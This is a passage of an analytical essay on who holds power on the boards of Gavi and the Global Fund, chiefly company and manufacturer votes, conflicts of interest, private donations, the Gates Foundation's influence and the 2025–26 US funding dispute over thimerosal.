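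The minutes attribute the question about the contingency fund only to industry. Suppliers are well placed to judge whether a reserve of a given size would keep a production line open. Gavi's staff promised to study wider economic trends in more depth and to finish contingency planning as they completed the strategy and introduced the country budgets. The full strategy was due to go to the Programme and Policy Committee in May 2026 and to the Board in July, so the warnings came early enough to affect it.

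The minutes contain no cost figures and no names of companies or vaccines at risk, so an outsider can't tell how serious the warnings were. A company about to stop making a vaccine would talk about rising costs and suppliers leaving, but so would a company that wants a higher price. Gavi can partly check such claims, for example against the bids UNICEF receives from competing manufacturers. The manufacturers gave the Board a specific and potentially useful warning, but in a discussion where nobody voted.

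### Sharing decisions and carrying them out

The Global Fund's appeal to "shared responsibility" rests on the idea that organisations work harder for a plan they helped make, and can less easily blame others when it goes wrong. Klabbers cites the political scientist Liliana Andonova, who sees partnerships such as Gavi as places to test closer collaboration with industry, funders and affected communities.

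Lidén supports the argument with the example of Roll Back Malaria, a campaign that international agencies began in 1998. At first, only agencies were partners, so NGOs and academics who cared about malaria could criticise the campaign from a position "wonderfully free from responsibility". UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, had given NGOs places on its governing board, and Lidén thinks this helped to win most of them over.

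Gavi is a second example. Its predecessor, the Children's Vaccine Initiative, was close to failure by 1998 because WHO and UNICEF were rivals within it. Lidén finds little in Gavi's original structure to distinguish it from that initiative except the personal involvement of the heads of WHO and UNICEF, the industry's accepted place on the board, and the Gates Foundation's money. But the money alone might explain why Gavi did better, since a grant of $750 million would have given almost any vaccine partnership a good start.

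WHO and UNAIDS had no votes on the Global Fund's first Board, and they came to see the new organisation as a competitor. WHO in particular complained that countries needed its technical help with grants but that nobody was paying for the extra work. Supporters of company and foundation votes could say that this is what happens when a board depends on organisations that have no vote. But the complaint was mainly about money and authority, and a vote would not have paid for the extra work.

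For companies, the commitment argument has a more basic weakness. A manufacturer's vote doesn't oblige any company to bid for a contract, keep its price down or go on making a vaccine. Those obligations come from contracts, such as the ten-year agreements with a maximum price that Gavi required participating manufacturers to sign when it wanted a steady supply of pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi's recusal rules also keep manufacturers from voting on many of the decisions they would have to carry out, which are the ones where their commitment would be most useful.

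The best answer is that a company decides whether to develop a vaccine or build a factory years before it signs a contract, and it has to guess whether Gavi will still be a reliable customer when the product is ready. Jacques-François Martin, who represented the industry at the 1998 vaccine summit, expected companies to trust a broad alliance more than one made up only of UNICEF, WHO and the World Bank. A place on the Board may well give companies confidence in Gavi as a customer. The argument would be much stronger with evidence that the companies most involved in the Board invested more or stayed in the market longer, but Lidén's history contains none.

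The argument fits the Global Fund's business seat better. The Global Fund's *Members* lists the seat's holder as Sherwin Charles, chief executive of Goodbye Malaria, which supports efforts to eliminate the disease in Eswatini, Mozambique and South Africa. An organisation like this helps carry out the work that the Board funds. The alternate, however, is Silas Holland, a policy executive at the drug company Merck.

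### How much money companies bring

In 2001, when governments were designing the Global Fund, the United States expected private donors to match government contributions dollar for dollar. Twelve years later, Lidén concluded that private money could not replace public money and did not add much to it.

Private giving has grown since then. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), a paper for its February Board meeting, puts private pledges at a record $1.34 billion. That was 11.3 per cent of the $11.9 billion pledged by late January, and it is about 10.6 per cent of the final $12.64 billion. But the Global Fund's "private sector" total includes foundations, which gave most of the money. A donor list from the Global Fund (2025) makes it possible to separate them:

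| Private donors | Pledges ($ million) | Share of $12.64 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates Foundation | 912.0 | 7.2% |
| Children's Investment Fund Foundation, Rockefeller Foundation and Skoll Foundation | 151.0 | 1.2% |
| (RED) and its corporate partners | 75.0 | 0.6% |
| Companies listed by name | 20.4 | 0.2% |
| Johnson & Johnson Foundation and Foundation S | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| Goodbye Malaria | 5.5 | Less than 0.1% |
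| Donors who asked not to be named | 162.0 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **1,336** | **10.6%** |

The named companies are the mining company Anglo American, the drug companies GSK (with its HIV business, ViiV) and Takeda, and Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical equipment. Together they pledged about $20 million, or roughly one dollar in every 620. (RED) is a charity brand that raises money with companies, partly through sales of branded products. Even counting (RED), Goodbye Malaria, the two company-linked foundations and every unnamed donor as business would bring the total to only about $273 million, or 2.2 per cent.

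Companies give little to Gavi too. Klabbers puts private contributions, apart from the Gates Foundation's, at about 2 per cent of Gavi's resources before matching. That figure includes other foundations and charities such as Comic Relief, so the companies' share must be smaller. At Gavi's 2025 summit, private donors made new commitments of more than $149 million, according to Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the Global Fund. This was under 2 per cent of the roughly $9 billion Gavi raised.

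Some of these gifts also needed a subsidy. In 2011 the British government and the Gates Foundation set aside about $110 million to match private donations to Gavi through 2015. The matching continued after that, and Gavi matched the €2.9 million that Unilever put into a campaign to promote vaccination and handwashing with soap. Klabbers doubts that Gavi would have spent money on such campaign material without Unilever. The campaign may have reached many more parents than Gavi could have reached alone, but it also encouraged them to use soap, which Unilever sells.

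The supporters' better point is that private donors can be quick and flexible. The Global Fund's *Global Fund Private Sector Partners to Drive Innovation, Equity, Access and Impact* (2025) argues that private money can speed up access to new products such as lenacapavir, a long-acting drug that prevents HIV. Private donors also made 84 per cent of the $185 million in extra pledges that the Fund secured after its 2022 replenishment conference, according to a July 2026 Global Fund paper. Such sums matter when governments have already fixed their budgets, but they are far too small to make up for large government cuts, as Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* points out.

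It is also doubtful that votes attract this money. Gavi's two company votes belong to vaccine makers, yet Unilever, the foundation of the delivery company UPS and the Spanish bank foundation "la Caixa" all gave without votes of their own. The Gates Foundation, which gives a great deal and has a permanent seat at Gavi, is a stronger example for supporters, but it also gives large sums to WHO, where it has no vote. Sridhar and Woods (2013) call the spread of disease-specific funds "highly successful" and associate it with narrow mandates, voluntary funding and boards that include non-governmental members. Donors may have liked the funds' narrow purpose more than the board seats.

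### Skills, and who benefits from them

Companies can also contribute people and expertise. An alliance of 200 companies that once coordinated the Global Fund's private-sector delegation promised in a CSRwire release to use business's "unique skills and expertise" against AIDS. More recently, Roche committed $1 million in technical help with diagnostic testing and medical waste, and HELP Logistics, part of the Kühne Foundation, offered to improve national supply chains. The software company Zenysis pledged $5.8 million in "co-investment" to support the Global Fund's work on AI and digital health systems.

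This help is useful if it meets a need that countries have identified, but it can also benefit the company commercially. Roche makes diagnostic tests, and a country with better laboratories can use more of them. Klabbers observes that such partnerships can raise a company's profile and help it enter new markets. Gavi set up 20 broadly similar partnerships between 2016 and 2020, including one that used Zipline's drones to deliver medical supplies. The chapter finds too little evidence to judge whether they helped vaccinate more children.

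A seat provides some skills that a donation would not, because company representatives can serve on committees and bring experience of running large organisations. The Global Fund's participant list for its 51st Board meeting names Paul Schaper of Merck as chair of the Ethics and Governance Committee. The choice made some sense, since a large drug company has plenty of experience with compliance rules. But it also meant that an employee of a company that sells HIV medicines led the committee that oversees the Board's standards of conduct. The Global Fund could have found the same skills in someone without that interest.

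### A funder inside the boardroom

The transparency argument is mainly about foundations. A foundation as rich as the Gates Foundation will influence global health whether or not it has a vote, and supporters would rather have it argue its case in front of governments than exert its influence elsewhere.

Klabbers compares Gavi with WHO. At Gavi, the foundation pays into a common pool and decides how to spend it together with donor governments, implementing countries and others, who hear its views and can oppose them. At WHO, the foundation is one of the largest funders but has no vote. When it gives earmarked money, which WHO may spend only on a purpose the foundation names, it can change what the agency works on without persuading the member states that formally govern it. Klabbers warns that such grants may undermine WHO's decision-making.

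Lidén sees a similar problem from WHO's side. The UN agencies had found no workable way to reflect the power of foundations and NGOs in formal decisions, which weakened the agencies' authority. A vote at least makes a funder's power official and limits it. On Gavi's Board, for example, the other members can outvote the Gates Foundation.

But a funder with a board seat can still give money outside the boardroom, as the Gates Foundation does. Board seats have not ended earmarking at the two organisations either. For example, private donors earmarked some of their money for the Global Fund's catalytic investments, and the Gates Foundation, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and Goodbye Malaria hold back part of their pledges for technical assistance related to the Global Fund's programmes. The two organisations also earmark money themselves. In 2021 WHO's chief of staff complained that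 WHO received "highly earmarked funding" from both and had become "in some ways a contractor to Gavi".

The openness that supporters describe extends mostly to other board members. Gavi publishes its minutes, but they usually attribute remarks to "Board members" or "one member". The minutes of the December 2025 market debate identify comments from industry and staff but none from the Gates Foundation, so a reader can't tell whether the foundation spoke or what it said.

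The Global Fund's donor list also does not name the donors of $162 million. The February Board paper mentions a pledge by MSD, the name Merck uses outside the United States and Canada, but the list has no entry for the company. The money may be part of (RED)'s total or the anonymous total. The public can't see how much MSD pledged, even though one of its employees is the alternate for the business seat.

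Supporters can fairly reply that WHO's member states have even less chance to question a private grant before it takes effect. A health minister on Gavi's Board can ask the Gates Foundation to defend its position and then vote against it. That is an advantage over grants from a donor with no seat on the board, but it applies only to decisions that come before the Board. The minister has no say over the money the foundation spends on vaccine companies, research or WHO.

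## The case against votes for drug and vaccine makers

Opponents of company votes object to letting a business help govern an organisation that buys its products, though most accept that companies have knowledge a buyer needs. The argument was fiercest in 2011, and it is mainly about Gavi because vaccine makers hold both of its company seats.

### The campaign of 2011

While Gavi was trying to raise $3.7 billion, Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which itself vaccinates millions of children, urged donors to ask for reforms in return. The MSF Access Campaign's *Why GAVI Needs to Do More To Ensure Lower Vaccine Prices* argued that Gavi had failed to bring vaccine prices down to affordable levels, partly because its major suppliers helped to set its policies. The charities wanted Gavi to publish the prices it paid, make suppliers compete harder and remove all drug companies from its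 Board.

They got the prices that May, when UNICEF published a full list, as Global Issues' *Corporate Influence Clouds Vaccine Pledging Conference* (2011) reported. In June donors pledged $4.3 billion, more than Gavi had asked for. Oxfam welcomed the money and again called for an end to the conflict of interest on the Board. The manufacturers still have both votes fifteen years later.

Light's *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI* (2011) blames much of the funding gap on Gavi's own decisions, above all its subsidy for pneumococcal vaccine, which it calls a costly "surplus contract". This criticism of Gavi's spending doesn't depend on company votes. Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up the $1.5 billion for the subsidy, and they could have made the same choice with no manufacturer on the Board.

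The campaigners also pointed to Crucell, a Dutch vaccine maker that Johnson & Johnson had recently bought. Crucell was about to take over the seat for makers in industrialised countries from the much larger GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Almost 60 per cent of its revenue in 2010 came from contracts funded by Gavi, according to Fierce Pharma's *GAVI board hit with conflict of interest woes*. It sold Gavi Quinvaxem, a vaccine against five diseases, under contracts worth €800 million between 2007 and 2012. Daniel Berman of MSF said that "some conflicts are too big to manage", since almost everything on the Board's agenda affected Crucell's profits. Jon Pender of GSK replied that anyone without a potential conflict "probably should not be at the table".

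Pender had a point, because a company with nothing to sell to Gavi would know little about the vaccines Gavi needs. But Berman's objection was partly one of degree, and Gavi could have met it without removing every company, for instance by excluding any that earns more than a set share of its revenue from Gavi's purchases. DCVMN's rules, by contrast, admit to its Gavi constituency only companies that supply Gavi or hope to.

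### What sellers stand to gain

A vaccine maker gains if Gavi pays more for each dose, buys more doses or adds the company's products to those it funds. Kamal-Yanni and Berman, in *Erring on the side of the poor and not profits*, a joint statement for Oxfam and MSF, called vaccine makers' board seats a "clear commercial conflict of interest". They saw Gavi's earlier reluctance to publish prices, its large subsidies to industry and its slow progress on prices as signs that the industry's way of thinking had spread through the organisation.

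They were replying to the economist Owen Barder, who had defended the seats in *Should We Pay Less for Vaccines?* (Center for Global Development, 2011). Barder, who had no funding from the industry, doubted that two members out of 27 had captured a board on which governments held ten seats. He added that anyone who suspected capture was assuming that Gavi paid too much, and that the charities had offered no evidence for this. He also asked why, if vaccines for poor countries were so profitable, more companies weren't rushing to make them.

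Barder also thought that paying too much was less risky than paying too little. An overpriced vaccine still saves lives more cheaply than almost any other kind of aid, and the profits attract new makers. If Gavi pays too little, companies may leave the market and children may miss out on vaccines.

Kamal-Yanni and Berman argued that companies develop most new vaccines for rich countries and recover their costs there. Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccine brought in more than $2.8 billion in 2008, so a low price in the poorest countries was unlikely to drive Pfizer out of the business. Kamal-Yanni and Berman didn't want companies to act as charities, or even to sell at cost. For diseases found mainly in poor countries, they thought guaranteed purchases and a target price agreed in advance would attract companies without high prices. The meningitis A vaccine for Africa had come about this way.

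How much harm the seats do therefore depends on whether Gavi overpays, but the conflict of interest exists either way. A supplier is the wrong member to vote on how far above cost Gavi should pay to keep suppliers interested, even if the right price is well above cost. Barder's post also weakens the charities' argument that Gavi's policies show company influence. If an economist with no money from the industry could favour generous prices, donor governments could too.

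Defenders of the seats can add that the two manufacturers on Gavi's board are rivals. An Indian company gains when Gavi looks for a cheaper alternative to a European or American product, and the holder of the other seat has reason to object. This rivalry probably limits each manufacturer's influence over prices and the choice between competing vaccines. It is a much weaker check on the size of Gavi's vaccine budget or the number of diseases it covers, because both kinds of manufacturer gain from more spending. The two board manufacturers stood aside from the vote on guaranteed vaccines in December 2025.

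Crucell's later experience supports the defenders, because whatever influence the company had didn't stop Gavi from helping a cheaper competitor. In 2013, less than two years after Crucell was due to join the Board, an Indian manufacturer agreed to supply a five-in-one vaccine, the type on which Crucell depended, for $1.19 a dose, and Gavi guaranteed the volume of the order. The average price a year earlier had been $2.17, according to Klabbers.

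Gavi said in its defence in 2011 that members with a direct conflict left the discussion and did not see the documents. KFF Health News' *Appointment Of Drug Company To GAVI Board Draws Criticism From NGOs* reports this assurance and a remark in the Financial Times that every member of the Board, including UNICEF, had a conflict. WHO and UNICEF can both receive money from Gavi, so a financial interest alone can't justify removing companies while keeping the agencies. Critics can reasonably reply that the agencies answer to governments and have no shareholders to pay. Still, an agency that relies on Gavi's money for its staff may defend a programme almost as stubbornly as a company defends a product.

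A stricter principle would deny a vote to anyone the organisation might pay. Neither board follows it. The Global Fund gives a vote to business but not to WHO, and Gavi gives votes to both.

### What a seat reveals

A company can profit from a board seat without voting. If it learns early that Gavi may fund a new vaccine or cut its orders for an old one, it can adjust its trials, factories and bids before competitors find out. DCVMN's representative shares Board papers with the constituency, but they don't reach firms that have not yet decided to make a vaccine for Gavi. These are the potential competitors that MSF and Oxfam wanted Gavi to attract.

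Gavi has since loosened the protection it described in 2011. Manufacturers with a conflict of interest now usually hear the discussion, which gives the Board, but also the companies, better information.

Supporters of the votes usually reply that suppliers need to know Gavi's plans because a new production line takes years to build. They do, but that is a reason to tell all manufacturers at the same time, much as UNICEF did when it published its prices. It is also hard to tell how much access to Board papers helps a company. Kamal-Yanni and Berman gave no example of a company that had used them to win a contract, though a company that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it.

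Manufacturers would keep this advantage if they lost their votes but kept their seats. Even the charities' own proposal, to consult manufacturers regularly but give them no place in decision-making, could recreate it. To prevent that, Gavi would have to consult any interested manufacturer or publish what it told the ones it consulted.

### Strategy and recusal

Recusal works best when it is clear which companies a decision will benefit. If the Board is choosing whether to pay for a malaria vaccine, everyone can see which companies make one. Recusal is harder to apply to a strategy, because no one can say in advance which company will benefit. Yet a strategy may determine how Gavi weighs low prices against having several suppliers, and so affect hundreds of later purchases. Manufacturers can therefore take part in the discussion that frames a decision and recuse themselves only when the Board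 makes it, as with Gavi's market strategy in December 2025.

More recent criticism focuses on this point. De Bengy Puyvallée, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *Global health partnerships for a post-2030 agenda*, argue that suppliers in organisations such as Gavi are also partners, with considerable influence over funding and strategy through board seats and lobbying. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they write, health partnerships took on much of the companies' financial risk without demanding enough in return to ensure fair access to the products. They say the partnerships' preference for voluntary cooperation also helped to rule out a temporary waiver of intellectual property rights.

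Companies that could make scarce vaccines had enormous bargaining power in 2020 and 2021, and governments that gave companies no board seats also signed contracts that favoured the makers. The COVID-19 example therefore doesn't show how much of the companies' influence came from their vote on Gavi's board. A manufacturer that lost its seat there could still lobby.

At a partners' meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in 2000, Gavi's first year, the vaccine executive Jean Stéphenne listed the industry's conditions for taking part in Gavi. According to *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity*, they included "reasonable prices", a credible and lasting market, respect for intellectual property, and safeguards against the resale of cheap vaccines in richer countries. The industry also wanted a ban on compulsory licensing, in which a government allows others to make a patented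 product without the owner's consent. Such terms can shape an organisation for decades, but the industry could set conditions because it was free to stay away, and it would have had that power without a vote.

Recusal rules weaken the case for letting manufacturers vote. If the rules work, manufacturers can't vote on most of the things they care about, and Gavi would lose little by abolishing their votes. If their votes still matter, it is because they can influence strategies, budgets and appointments that affect later sales, which is what critics object to. But if companies get most of their influence from hearing and joining the board's discussions, taking away their votes won't change Gavi's policies much.

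### The people who lack seats

Companies may also take up room that others need. Kent Buse and Andrew Harmer, then at the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, reviewed evaluations of 23 health partnerships. Buse and Harmer (2007), in *Seven habits of highly effective global public-private health partnerships*, listed among the partnerships' bad habits a failure to give some of the people concerned a voice in decisions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Health Partnerships* gives their figures for board membership, which look rather different from the two boards today:

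| Share of board members or votes | Average in Buse and Harmer's review | Gavi today | Global Fund today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 23% | 7% (2 of 27) | 5% (1 of 20) |
| Poorer countries | 17% | 19% (5 of 27) | 35% (7 of 20) |
| NGOs and communities | 5% | 4% (1 of 27) | 15% (3 of 20) |

The categories don't match exactly, because the review counted representatives from low- and lower-middle-income countries, while the other columns count the votes of implementing governments. Even so, the complaint hardly fits the Global Fund, where implementing governments have seven times as many votes as business. It fits Gavi better, because vaccine makers there have twice as many votes as civil society, whose single member has to represent everyone from village health workers to international charities.

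Buse himself complained that funders were "crowding out civil society and people from the South". He and Harmer also proposed milder remedies than MSF and Oxfam did. They wanted standards for choosing partners, proper management of conflicts of interest and more openness. A board could adopt all of these without removing companies.

The most radical recent proposal comes from Germany, in Seitz's (2026) *Global Health in Crisis*, a briefing for three German and European organisations including the Protestant charity Brot für die Welt. Seitz objects that companies on such boards have a say over public money without answering to the public, and recommends that the German government and WHO review their existing memberships and join partnerships only if they are limited to dialogue. In areas where lobbying is especially intense, such as drug prices, Seitz wants governments to shut industry out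 of policymaking, on the model of WHO's tobacco treaty.

The objection about public money is serious, and better conflict rules would not answer it. The proposed remedy would be drastic, since Germany is one of Gavi's large donors and Gavi exists to spend money. The comparison with tobacco is weak, because a health ministry wants people to smoke less and can do without cigarette makers' advice, while Gavi wants vaccine makers to produce more. More usefully, De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues argue that the right mix of partners depends on the task, and that companies should have less influence over policy on conditions such as obesity and liver disease, to which food and alcohol companies contribute.

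### Heineken and the search for an executive director

In January 2018, the Global Fund announced a partnership with the brewer Heineken, which was to share its skill at getting goods to remote parts of Africa so that medicines could reach them more reliably. Public health groups protested that heavy drinking makes people more vulnerable to tuberculosis and HIV, and that the deal would improve a brewer's image in a growing market. The Global Fund suspended the partnership that March, after reports that women who promoted Heineken's beer in African bars faced sexual exploitation.

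The dispute is a warning about corporate partners in general, but it is little evidence about the business seat. Heineken could have made a similar agreement with an organisation that kept companies off its board. It also didn't stand to gain in the way a vaccine maker does at Gavi, because the Global Fund doesn't buy its products. The case is relevant to the seat mainly because the bylaws don't exclude any industry from it. The Board could use its minimum standards for members to bar companies whose products worsen the three diseases.

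A drug company executive was among the finalists when the Board appointed Mark Dybul as the organisation's executive director in October 2026. Lutz Hegemann, one of the four unsuccessful finalists, was an executive at Novartis, a Swiss company that makes malaria medicines. Sassmannshausen reports that the other three were the outgoing head of a vaccine-development coalition, the American head of Save the Children and a Tanzanian diplomat.

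Before Hegemann, another candidate had come from the industry. Subhanu Saxena reached the shortlist for executive director of the Global Fund in February 2017, six months after stepping down as chief executive of the Indian drug company Cipla. Six million Africans were taking Cipla's HIV drugs by 2015, and the Fund was a major customer. Some people feared that American officials would object. allAfrica's *Global Fund to 'Restart' Search for New Executive Director* quotes the Fund's communications director, Seth Faison, as replying that the executive director does not oversee drug purchases and could stand aside from decisions that might involve a conflict. The Board abandoned the search without interviewing Saxena or the other remaining candidate, but Saxena's connection to Cipla was only one of several complaints. The other candidate had shared posts attacking Donald Trump, and a third had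 withdrawn and criticised the process.

Later that year, a new shortlist included Anil Soni, who worked for the drug maker Mylan, according to Devex's *Who is on the shortlist for Global Fund's new executive director*. The Board chose Peter Sands, a former banker. This was the third successive search in which a current or recent drug executive reached the final round but did not get the job.

These searches show that a career in the drug industry doesn't disqualify someone from leading the Global Fund, but they don't show that the business seat helped any of the candidates. In 2026 a nomination committee picked the finalists, according to *Global Fund Executive Director Selection Moves to Final Phase with Five Finalists* (2026), and the Board, where business has one vote, then chose among them. An executive director from the industry would also have a different conflict of interest from that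 of a company's representative on the Board. The director leaves the old employer and works full-time for the Global Fund, although shares, pensions and loyalties may remain, while the representative still draws a salary from the company.

### A voice without a vote

The simplest alternative is to let companies attend and speak but not vote, as WHO and the World Bank do at the Global Fund. Kamal-Yanni and Berman went a little further and wanted companies to be consulted from outside, under a new, independent governing structure.

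If Gavi made its two manufacturer seats non-voting, the board would have 25 votes instead of 27, and nine members could block a motion instead of ten. As a side effect, Gavi's nine unaffiliated members could stop any motion by themselves. At the Global Fund, the donor group without the business vote would have nine members and need six votes to approve a motion, compared with seven now. Four members could still block it.

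Newer organisations have left companies out from the start. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Its *Articles of Association* (2025) reserve no board seat for industry. They give three of the board's 12 votes to governments and international organisations that fund CEPI, one to a foundation or other non-profit funder, and eight to people who sit as individuals.

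The articles require the board to take account of the industry's views, along with those of governments, academics and civil society, but let it decide how to gather them. The board must also consult its Scientific Advisory Committee and the Joint Coordination Group, though neither can give it instructions. The chairs of both bodies can attend board meetings and speak but not vote, and the board can send them out when it discusses confidential matters.

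CEPI's articles do not stop the board from electing a company executive as an individual member, and Rajeev Venkayya served on the board while running the vaccine business of the Japanese company Takeda. Such a member must use independent judgement and act in CEPI's interests, and has no constituency to report to. Seitz lists CEPI among the organisations with companies in their highest governing bodies, which is misleading if it suggests that companies hold seats there as they do at Gavi.

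Companies might also gain a say at CEPI through its Investors Council, which is made up of organisations that contribute to the general fund. The council must approve any single investment above $100 million before the board takes the final decision. CEPI's articles refer only to "legal entities", so a company that gave money could apparently join. It could not, however, fill any of the four board seats that the council controls.

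CEPI is a useful test of the claim that companies won't cooperate without a vote. It depends on vaccine developers as much as Gavi does, and companies have taken its money and worked on its projects without a board seat of their own. The comparison is imperfect because CEPI pays companies to develop vaccines, while Gavi needs them to keep supplying vaccines for years at low prices.

Unitaid has no company seats either. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022 to help countries prepare for outbreaks, began with 21 votes: nine for donor governments, nine for governments eligible for its grants, two for civil society and one for foundations. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues describe both CEPI and the Pandemic Fund as copies of the Gavi and Global Fund model. If so, the founders of both left out the reserved company vote.

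A board without company seats can still face accusations of favouring companies. When CEPI's board adopted a shortened policy on access to the vaccines it funds, a critic complained in Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* that members who might have spoken up for developing countries had missed the meeting. One of them, the Indian scientist Gagandeep Kang, replied that the board had discussed the policy at length in person, by e-mail and by phone. An external review later recommended representatives from civil society and from low- and middle-income countries, according to Devex's *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*. CEPI's 2025 articles reserve no seat for poorer countries and let a civil society group claim one only as a funder, but the board may elect people from either background as individuals.

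## The case that donors and the Gates Foundation hold too much power

Some critics think the argument over company votes should focus on large donors instead, because the number of votes is a poor guide to who has power. The Global Fund and Gavi depend on voluntary contributions, and a large donor can give less next time if it dislikes the board's decisions. Governments that receive grants also have votes, but they can't make a comparable threat.

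Sridhar and Woods argued in a 2013 article that the new health funds look like shared institutions, but that their narrow mandates and voluntary funding let a few donors use them for their own aims. They called this "Trojan multilateralism." A donor that wants more spending on malaria, for instance, can fund a body that works on malaria instead of persuading WHO's member states to change their priorities.

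Brown (2010) argued in *Safeguarding Deliberative Global Governance* that giving every sector a seat on the Global Fund's Board does not by itself make the discussion equal, and that the Board needed stronger procedures to stop donors from dominating it. The two-group vote gives recipients some protection, since they can reject a motion that every donor supports. But a veto is of limited use to a country that needs the money, because it can't make anyone pay for a better policy.

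### The Gates Foundation's money and priorities

The Gates Foundation had committed $4.1 billion to Gavi by June 2022, and in June 2025 it pledged $1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030. CIDRAP's *Gates Foundation pledges $1.6 billion to bolster Gavi's childhood vaccine efforts* calls the foundation Gavi's largest private donor and puts its contributions over 25 years at $7.7 billion. The two totals probably cover different things, because the foundation is unlikely to have given almost as much in three years as in the previous twenty-two.

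The Gates Foundation announced its new $1.6 billion pledge a day before the Brussels summit, which it hosted with the European Union. The pledge is about 18 per cent of the $9 billion that Gavi secured there, a total that includes money left over from the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Reuters' *Global vaccine group Gavi secures $9 billion after funding summit* (2025). The foundation has one of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, or less than 4 per cent. Germany pledged less than half as much and shares its vote with Australia, South Korea, Ireland and Luxembourg.

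Defenders reply that governments still supply most of the money. Even at Gavi, where the foundation is most important, roughly four-fifths of the funding comes from other sources, mainly governments. If board votes were allocated by contribution, the foundation would have about five at Gavi. Its share of the latest pledges to the Global Fund is only about 7 per cent.

This is a good answer to the claim that the foundation controls Gavi, but a weaker one to the claim that Gavi can't risk displeasing it. The United States stopped its funding in 2025 and Britain, Gavi's largest government donor, announced a 40 per cent cut in foreign aid, so no government was likely to replace the foundation's $1.6 billion. The foundation can also decide alone, while donor governments have to agree before they can act together. Whatever it pledges, the foundation keeps its permanent seat at Gavi.

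The foundation's influence may be greatest over what counts as a good use of money. *The GAVI Alliance and the 'Gates approach' to health system strengthening* (Storeng, 2014) examines how Gavi came to fund health systems as well as vaccines. Health system strengthening can mean paying for the staff, clinics and records that all kinds of care depend on. Storeng found that Gavi adopted the language of this broader work but favoured targeted technical solutions with measurable results, which people in global health had come to call the "Gates approach". Gavi can count the doses it delivers much more easily than it can measure the benefits of a better-run clinic.

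Gavi planned to cut money for health systems, among other things, for 2026 to 2030, and several Board members warned of the risks in December 2025. The planned cut is consistent with Storeng's account, but it doesn't show that the foundation was responsible. Gavi's founders created it to supply vaccines, and many governments also like to show taxpayers results they can count. Gavi might well have made similar choices without the Gates Foundation.

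Harman (2016) examined the foundation's right to this influence in *The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and Legitimacy in Global Health Governance*. Voters can't replace the foundation's trustees as they can a government that spends aid badly, so its claim to a seat has to rest on other things, such as its expertise, its results and the willingness of governments to work with it. Some governments on the boards aren't accountable to voters either. Burkina Faso, whose army took power in 2022, fills one of Gavi's seats for implementing countries. Still, a government can claim to speak for the people who will receive the vaccines.

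The foundation sometimes provides large sums to support vaccine makers. In August 2020, it provided $150 million, which Gavi passed on to the Serum Institute of India to help it make COVID-19 vaccines. Such grants can give Gavi more suppliers and lower prices, and the foundation doesn't make them for profit. But the foundation could become attached to a product it has supported for years, and then help decide whether Gavi should buy it. Gavi's declarations of interest for July 2026 list only one interest for Greg Widmyer, his post at the foundation. They don't list the vaccine makers that the foundation funds, so an outsider can't use them to work out when a Board decision would help one of those companies.

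### The United States and thimerosal

The United States gave Gavi about $1.3 billion between 2020 and 2024, more than any other government except Britain. On 25 June 2025, the day the Brussels summit ended, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr announced that the funding would stop. He accused Gavi of ignoring vaccine safety but offered no evidence. The decision cost Gavi around $300 million a year. American money had made up about 13 per cent of its funding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration unfreezes $773 million for Gavi global vaccine effort*.

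The dispute came to centre on thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. Health workers in poorer countries often use vials that hold several doses because they are cheaper. Thimerosal kills bacteria and fungi that may get in each time someone draws a dose. The United States and Europe switched to single-dose vaccines without it about 25 years ago. According to Sassmannshausen's *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (2026), around 14 per cent of Gavi's vaccines contain it, including the five-in-one vaccine. Anti-vaccine groups have long linked thimerosal to autism. Many studies have found no link, and the European Medicines Agency and the American Academy of Pediatrics consider thimerosal safe.

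At Gavi's Board meeting in December 2025, a member whom the minutes don't name raised concerns about thimerosal and about whooping-cough vaccines. The member indicated that the United States would suspend direct funding and access to a credit line from the Development Finance Corporation, an American government lender, unless Gavi changed its range of vaccines. Anne Schuchat, who chairs the Programme and Policy Committee and was once a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, replied that Gavi followed the highest standards of evidence and that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety in multi-dose vials.

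Devex reported that by January the United States had lost its seat because it had not made a pledge, and that Mark Kevin Lloyd, its representative since 2025, was no longer on Gavi's list of members. The US continued to make demands. An official at its health department told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that the government would pay nothing until Gavi began phasing out vaccines with thimerosal. Gavi confirmed receiving the request and promised to follow the scientific consensus.

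Gavi then softened its position. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that Gavi was moving away from these vaccines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that it was time to re-engage. On 29 July the American government announced that it would release $600 million that Congress had approved for 2025 and 2026, after Gavi committed, in the State Department's words, "to work towards transitioning mercury-containing vaccines".

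The United States therefore won a commitment on vaccine choice while it had no vote. The Board list for the meeting of 1 and 2 July, four weeks before the announcement, included no US member. This is the clearest recent case of a donor using money to get something from Gavi that it had failed to get by argument. The evidence on thimerosal's safety had not changed since Schuchat's reply in December.

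It is less clear how much Gavi gave up. It told Health Policy Watch that it had begun supporting a six-in-one vaccine and a newer meningitis vaccine in 2023, and that a shortage of money had held back the change. Any further change would need the Board's approval and depend on what countries wanted, what manufacturers could produce and what Gavi could afford. Gavi may have promised little more than to speed up an existing plan. But even a sensible switch can do harm if countries have to stop using a cheap multi-dose vaccine before they have enough of its replacement.

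Pressure also came from within the United States. Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that approves spending, had led a campaign to release the money. Without them, the administration might have held out for a firmer promise or paid nothing.

The second condition was that none of the money should reach WHO through Gavi. Gavi accepted, explaining that other donors' money already covered its payments to WHO and that it would spend the American money on vaccines. Since one dollar can replace another, the restriction may change little in practice, as long as other donors keep paying for WHO's share.

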